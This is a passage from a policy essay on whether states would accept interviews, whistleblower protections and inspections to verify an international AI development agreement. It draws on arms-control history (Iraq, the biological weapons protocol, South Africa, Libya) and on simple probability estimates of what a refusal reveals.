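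Ordinary interviews do badly by this standard, because nobody can audit or limit what an inspector remembers. A pooled total does much better, but comparing totals over time can still expose an individual. If 200 people produce three reports in March, and the same people without one engineer produce two in April, the Prover has reason to suspect that engineer. It could even arrange the absence as a test. The system could guard against this by revealing only whether the total had reached the threshold and by refusing to release results for small or hand-picked groups.

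Disclosure is harder to limit in conversations with an AI interviewer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses transcripts that people use to oversee AI systems, and concludes that even accurate transcripts can gradually disclose a hidden fact. The decision to end an exchange can also reveal information. The paper suggests restricting access to transcripts, shortening the exchanges or reporting results less precisely, but each of these could make the oversight less accurate.

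The Prover could inspect each message before it left the protected computer. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) argues for giving users of confidential AI services a similar power. Its example is OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which automatically reviews users' activity and discloses only predefined safety signals. Even such limited outputs may reveal more than intended. Under a treaty, the Prover could safely approve the form of the message, such as one of three words, but it should not be able to stop a particular verdict, because it would then block "inconsistent".

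Even a test that found no leaks would not show that the model can't leak. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes finding one prompt that makes a model leak from certifying that no prompt in a defined range will leak more than an agreed amount. A search with a limited budget can find such a prompt, but it can also miss leaks. A hostile intelligence service might spend far more on searching than the treaty's technical body did.

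Daley recommends joint tests before governments settle their negotiating positions. He cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises. To test interviews, two countries could give volunteers invented secrets, tell some of them about an invented violation, and measure what inspectors learned through each channel. This would give negotiators measured error rates in place of assumed ones, although volunteers would not face the threats that might silence an engineer.

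## When states accept these methods and when they refuse

Joint tests could show how often interviews catch a violation and how much else they reveal. A state with a lot to protect might still refuse a method that did well. Harack and colleagues expect this where the stakes are high, and write that a robust mechanism based on interviews "would never be agreed to". Other researchers, though, list interviews among the methods states could use soonest.

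### Why interviews might be unacceptable

Harack and colleagues make their argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An interview helps the Verifier only if the interviewee knows something about compliance and reveals it. A rule that staff must tell the truth guarantees neither.
2. When the stakes are high, the Prover will go to great lengths to keep people who know of a violation away from the inspectors, and to ensure that the rest of them are loyal.
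3. To overcome this, inspectors would have to question many people freely and at length.
4. Interviews of that kind would also reveal secrets that matter to the Prover's security, so the Prover would refuse them.

The argument depends on an unstated assumption that the questioning is long and free. States do accept weaker interviews, even on serious matters. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they let inspectors question staff as long as officials can attend and object. The argument is therefore that a state will reject any interview good enough to expose its violations.

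Harack and colleagues conclude that when little is at stake, however, interviews across an organisation could give the Verifier fairly high certainty, because the Prover has less reason to arrange an elaborate deception and loses less if someone says too much.

The claim that states will never accept these methods is too strong, since the Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory for decades before it accepted them in the INF Treaty. Harack and colleagues chose pessimistic assumptions so that their proposals would work even in bad conditions. They assume that armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work. An agreement limited to commercial laboratories might be less demanding. But a state acts on the harm it fears, which may be greater than the harm an interview would do, so showing that the real leaks are small might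 not persuade it.

### Technical readiness and political consent

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a "High" feasibility rating to interviews and to whistleblower programmes backed by asylum, both of which states could set up in less than a year. An appendix explains that "High" means there are no major technological hurdles. All the ratings assume political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the appendix warns that its assumptions are very optimistic. The rating is therefore only weak evidence that states would agree to these methods, though it has some relevance because methods that are especially intractable politically are supposed to get a "Low".

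Baker and colleagues also mainly ask what interviews could do once states adopt them. They propose agreeing on the questions beforehand, which shows that they share the worry about leaks. So most of the disagreement is only apparent, because interviews can be ready to use and still be unacceptable to the states that would have to submit to them.

The remaining disagreement is about how high stakes affect governments. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 2001 attacks led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, in the first case between enemies. Harack and colleagues expect high stakes to make states more secretive. They can both be right, because "stakes" can mean a disaster that both sides want to avoid or an advantage that one side could lose to the other.

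An accident can make a government more or less willing to accept interviews, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose interviews would raise a treaty's chance of preventing a disaster from 50 to 60 per cent, and a government values preventing it at 100 units. The interviews are then worth 10 units to the government. If it expects leaks to do 15 units of harm, it refuses. If an accident convinces it that the disaster would be three times as bad, the interviews are worth 30 units and it accepts. But if the same accident also convinces it that AI will decide the next war, it may expect leaks to do 40 units of harm and refuse again.

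The US government faces some pressure to cooperate. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for it to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP wants Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the same talks as vulnerable to disputes over access, verification and security, because the two governments are still competing over chips, talent and military uses of AI. Berkowitz reported that the White House said in September the dialogue would meet by November, but agreeing to meet does not commit either government to accepting interviews.

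*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with governments and companies.

### What the treaty drafts ask for

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that surpasses people at all mental tasks. The draft limits large training runs and bans some research. Interviews are especially necessary for the research ban, because a few people with ordinary computers could break it without leaving any trace in a data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000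 technical staff, perhaps hundreds of them critical to the most advanced work, so they think it may be feasible to keep track of many of these people.

Even so, the interview clause is mild. It lists interviews among the mechanisms that a technical body "could" use. American and Chinese officials would question people who used to do banned research or who now work in related fields, and the interviewee's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. A researcher with something to report might therefore have to do it in front of the government that could punish them. The Security Council demanded much more of Iraq in 2002, when it gave inspectors the right to exclude Iraqi officials from interviews.

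The draft treaty protects a state's secrets less well than its right to be present at interviews. Interviewers' findings would go into reports that keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible, but another article requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. An interviewee who explained a banned method might also come close to breaking the treaty, which forbids sharing prohibited research.

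Inspections of suspected sites would need the unanimous approval of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, which makes the treaty easier for a great power to sign but harder to enforce against it. MIRI's May 2026 summary of the treaty keeps this rule. A similar draft, *Article X*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under that draft, a majority of the council can approve an inspection, so no single government could block one once the council had more than two members.

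MIRI also gives interviews a minor place in its summary of the verification research, recommending whistleblower programmes in the main text and adding in a footnote that "Prearranged insider interviews may also be helpful."

These drafts are some evidence for Harack and colleagues' view. Scher and colleagues believe that the alternative to their agreement may be human extinction, yet even they ask for interviews that a government could supervise. They also admit that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and list leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks.

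### Iraq and its ruler's bodyguards

Iraq accepted inspections in 1991 as part of the Gulf War ceasefire, while under sanctions that were supposed to last until it disarmed. It then obstructed UNSCOM for most of the decade. Some of this was concealment, since Iraq was still hiding documents and lying about its biological programme in 1995. But the obstruction continued after that, when there was much less left to find.

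The political scientist Gregory Koblentz attributes much of Iraq's resistance to UN weapons inspectors to regime security, which means protecting a ruler from coups and assassination rather than a country from invasion. The Special Security Organisation and the Special Republican Guard had helped hide Iraq's weapons programmes, and they also protected Saddam Hussein. To learn how Iraq hid its weapons programmes, the UN inspectors (UNSCOM) had to study how these units moved, communicated and guarded buildings. Anyone planning to kill or overthrow Saddam would have wanted the same information.

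He had grounds for suspicion. In June 1996 Iraq kept inspectors out of several Special Republican Guard sites, and that month its security services broke up a CIA-backed coup plot. UNSCOM had begun to intercept the radio messages of Iraqi security units, with help from the United States and other governments. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that American agents had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, without telling UNSCOM.

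In December 1998, after the inspectors had left, American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox. Of the 100 targets that the military analyst William Arkin counted, 13 were linked to banned weapons or missiles and 49 belonged to the regime itself, including palaces, secret police and guard units. Scher and colleagues cite Desert Fox as a precedent for using force against a state that breaks an agreement. A government deciding whether to let foreigners question its engineers could treat the bombing as a reason to refuse, because the inspectors had spent years learning about the organisations that were attacked.

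Saddam told an American interrogator in 2004 that he had also wanted to keep Iran from learning how weak Iraq had become. The British Admiralty had objected to inspections in 1932 for much the same reason.

Iraq was still not innocent, because it had repeatedly lied. But its officials would have turned inspectors away from the same buildings whether they feared for Saddam's life or were hiding documents. The case shows that a state without the forbidden weapons can behave much like one that has them. Narrower access can also keep inspections going for a time. In February 1998, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan agreed that diplomats would accompany the inspectors to eight presidential sites, and Iraq let them in that spring. By the end of the year, Iraq had stopped cooperating altogether.

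### The United States and the biological weapons protocol

Democracies also refuse such methods. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty. Government experts had already examined 21 possible measures, including interviews. By 2001 the draft combined declarations, short visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. It would have left host governments considerable control over what visitors saw.

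In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would do little to catch violators and would put national security and business secrets at risk. These objections closely match Harack and colleagues' argument. Negotiators had weakened the inspections to make them acceptable, but Washington still thought they would reveal too much for what they would achieve.

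Six weeks later The New York Times disclosed that American agencies had secretly tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and built a small germ factory from commercial equipment. The government called this work defensive. According to the newspaper, the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. If so, the United States refused partly because inspectors would have found work that it considered legal but that looked like a violation. An AI developer that builds dangerous models to study them could be in the same position.

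Washington's European allies were willing to accept the draft. They also had drug companies to protect, but they probably had less biodefence work to keep secret. President George W. Bush's administration was also sceptical of arms control treaties in general, and withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty the next year, so fear of leaks may not have been its only reason for rejecting the draft.

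### South Africa, Libya and the role of pressure

South Africa is the best-known example of a state that opened a secret weapons programme to inspectors largely by choice. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of the country's six nuclear bombs in 1990, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. In March 1993 he told parliament that the bombs had existed and invited the IAEA to check that they were gone. Inspectors visited the former weapons sites, examined production records and talked to people who had worked in the programme.

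By then South Africa had much less to lose. The wars on its borders had ended, the white government was negotiating its own replacement, and engineers had taken the bombs apart. Officials had destroyed the weapon designs before the inspectors came. An engineer could still have described a design from memory, but that could not have weakened the country's deterrent because it no longer had one.

The same government was more guarded about its chemical and biological programme, which it had not declared. The United States and Britain had to press for information, and they worried that the programme's head, Wouter Basson, would sell his knowledge to Libya. In 1995 President Nelson Mandela's government rehired him, partly to keep him under control.

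Libya had more to gain from openness and more to fear from refusing. Its officials began secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began. In October the two countries intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. American and British experts then visited Libyan sites and spoke to scientists there. In December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and within a year the United States had lifted most of its sanctions. Scholars still disagree about how much the threat of force mattered compared with the rewards.

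After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, Libya's new government declared chemical shells that he had kept hidden. His fate became an argument against following his example. NATO aircraft had supported the rebels who killed him, and North Korean officials said Libya had been tricked into disarming. The governments that had welcomed Gaddafi's decision to disarm could not guarantee how they would act later, which is the commitment problem in Coe and Vaynman's model.

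| Case | Main pressure to accept | What the state still had to protect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–1998 | Military defeat and sanctions | The ruler's life, military weakness, hidden documents | Formal acceptance, then obstruction |
| United States, 2001 | Diplomatic pressure from allies | Secret biodefence work and business secrets | Refusal |
| South Africa, 1993 | Little, beyond suspicion of its past | Very little, after destroying the bombs and designs | Broad access |
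| Libya, 2003 | Sanctions, interception and fear of attack, with large rewards | Some chemical weapons | Broad but incomplete access |

Harack and colleagues' claim is about what states would agree to. A counterexample would be a state that freely let a rival question the staff of a military programme it was still running, and none of these cases fits. Iraq accepted interviews in 2002 under threat of war, and South Africa accepted questions about a programme it had already given up.

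Nobody can impose interviews on the United States or China, but together those two could put heavy pressure on smaller countries to accept them under an AI agreement. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the Americans and the Chinese conduct the interviews, including those of researchers from other countries. A French or Indian laboratory might therefore have to let both question its researchers, even though its own government would conduct no interviews.

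### What a refusal proves

Baker and colleagues note that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. A treaty could also make the refusal itself a violation. A refusal is weaker evidence of some other violation if innocent states often refuse too.

Suppose the Verifier thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the Prover is violating the treaty, and that violators refuse interviews 90 per cent of the time. If complying states refuse only 10 per cent of the time, then in 100 such cases violators would refuse 27 times and complying states 7 times. A refusal would raise the chance of a violation to 79 per cent (27 out of 34). If complying states refuse 70 per cent of the time, they would refuse 49 times, and a refusal would raise the chance only to 36 per cent (27 out of 76).

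| How often complying states refuse | Chance of a violation after a refusal | Chance of a violation after acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 5% |
| 30% | 56% | 6% |
| 50% | 44% | 8% |
| 70% | 36% | 13% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |

If both kinds of state refuse equally often, the Verifier learns nothing from the answer. The calculation also assumes that the Prover does not choose its answer to mislead. A violator that has prepared its staff well might accept interviews to look innocent, which would make acceptance less reassuring than the last column suggests.

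The cases suggest that complying states often refuse when they have important secrets to protect. Iraq refused although it no longer had its banned weapons, and the United States refused while saying that it had no offensive biological programme. Iran's refusal to let the IAEA interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh is hard to interpret for the same reason. The lower rows of the table are therefore probably the realistic ones when the stakes are high. A government that went to war over a refusal, or even withdrew from a treaty, would be acting on poor evidence.

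The Verifier can make a refusal more informative by offering something less intrusive. Suppose the Prover has refused full interviews, the chance of a violation is now 36 per cent, and the Verifier proposes a pooled yes-or-no system. Among states that refused interviews, 10 per cent of those complying and 60 per cent of those violating would also refuse this system. A second refusal would then raise the chance of a violation to about 77 per cent. The other violators would accept because they expected to defeat the system.

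If an agreement made refusal a violation in itself, complying states would have a stronger reason to accept interviews, because refusing would bring a penalty. A refusal would therefore be more suspicious. But a state with important secrets could anticipate this and decline to join. The United States never had to refuse an inspector under the biological weapons protocol, because it had rejected the protocol.

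### What could make interviews acceptable

Reciprocity has mixed effects. If each side can question the other's engineers, each has a reason not to abuse the right, because the other could respond in kind. But governments also become more careful about what they demand, as Washington did when it realised that Soviet inspectors could enter American factories. The same rules can also expose one country more than the other if it keeps more of its AI work secret.

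Argentina and Brazil show reciprocity working between former rivals. Each distrusted the other's nuclear programme. In the late 1980s, after both had returned to civilian rule, their presidents visited each other's secret enrichment plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. The rivalry had weakened before the inspections began, so the case does not show that reciprocity can overcome a strong rivalry. Brazil also kept protecting its technology. In 2004 it hid its centrifuges from IAEA inspectors behind screens, and the two sides had to negotiate what the inspectors could see.

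Using a third party as the Verifier might reassure the Prover that nobody is trying to steal its secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that an international body would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews. Harack and colleagues suggest starting with third-party inspectors and gradually moving to direct ones. The third party could at first delay its reports to the rival state, and the two sides would shorten the delay as they gained confidence.

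UNSCOM shows how a third party can fail. It was a United Nations body, but governments lent it many of its inspectors and much of its equipment, and the United States used this arrangement to spy. Its successor, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors directly. That removed one route for spying, though an inspector on the UN payroll can still have contacts in an intelligence service.

Lowering the stakes may be easier than changing the Verifier. States could begin with agreements that do not affect their security, such as sharing research on AI risks or running a joint project. Harack and colleagues also describe temporary exemptions, which would let a state keep a limited number of sites or computing projects out of inspection at first and give up the exemptions over time. Other states could still get some idea of how much secret work a state is doing from the number of exemptions it keeps. But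 the exempt sites and projects would also be an obvious place for a violator to hide prohibited work.

Choosing sites for data centres carefully could help more than any rule about what interviewers may ask. Harack and colleagues advise states not to put AI data centres next to sensitive sites, because inspectors would learn little from walking past racks of AI chips but could learn too much from seeing new weapons. Separate sites would also limit what staff can reveal in interviews. The engineer in the hypothetical case knows about the weapons programme only because it uses the hall next door, and would have nothing to reveal about it if it were in another city.

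Other evidence could reduce the need for interviews. When two checks are independent, Harack and colleagues multiply a violator's chances of evading each to get the chance of evading both. Suppose a violator would evade interviews 80 per cent of the time. With no other checks, interviews would catch one violator in five. If equipment in the data centres already catches 95 per cent of violators, adding interviews lowers the chance of escape only from 5 to 4 per cent. Leaks from the interviews would harm the Prover about as much in either case.

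So states will need interviews most in the first years of an agreement, before the monitoring equipment is ready, when they are also likely to trust each other least. Later, inspectors might question only the technicians who install and repair the equipment, and only about tampering. The equipment would help less in verifying a ban on research, since devices attached to chips cannot detect ideas.

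### Defection without permission

A state can prevent interviews on its own territory by rejecting a treaty clause, but it can't prevent defection that way, because the receiving state can admit a defector under its own laws. Scher and colleagues cite two American laws, neither of which required Moscow's consent. The CIA Act of 1949 allowed the United States to admit up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons and other advanced technology.

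A treaty could still make defection safer. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, states would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, provide travel documents and help arrange their journey. States could not use confidentiality agreements to silence whistleblowers, and punishing them would violate the treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the IAEA's safeguards protects informants in this way. Their draft also borrows a promise from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that states will not interfere with each other's satellites and similar means of monitoring. States accepted that promise for satellites, which they could hardly stop anyway, but have not made a comparable one for each other's informants.

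The protection would be hardest to use in the countries where people most need it. An engineer in China who already needs official approval to travel would have to either request it or reveal that they were a whistleblower to claim safe passage. The draft forbids states from restricting someone's movements in retaliation for a report, but general travel controls that applied before the report are not retaliation. A government could therefore accept the clause and keep most of its control over who leaves.

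Paying whistleblowers raises a similar problem. Scher and colleagues consider the idea, but note that states might see it as paying people to betray their country. A Verifier can offer payment without the Prover's consent, but if the Prover responds by isolating its staff, the Verifier could lose its interviews with everyone else by trying to attract one defector.
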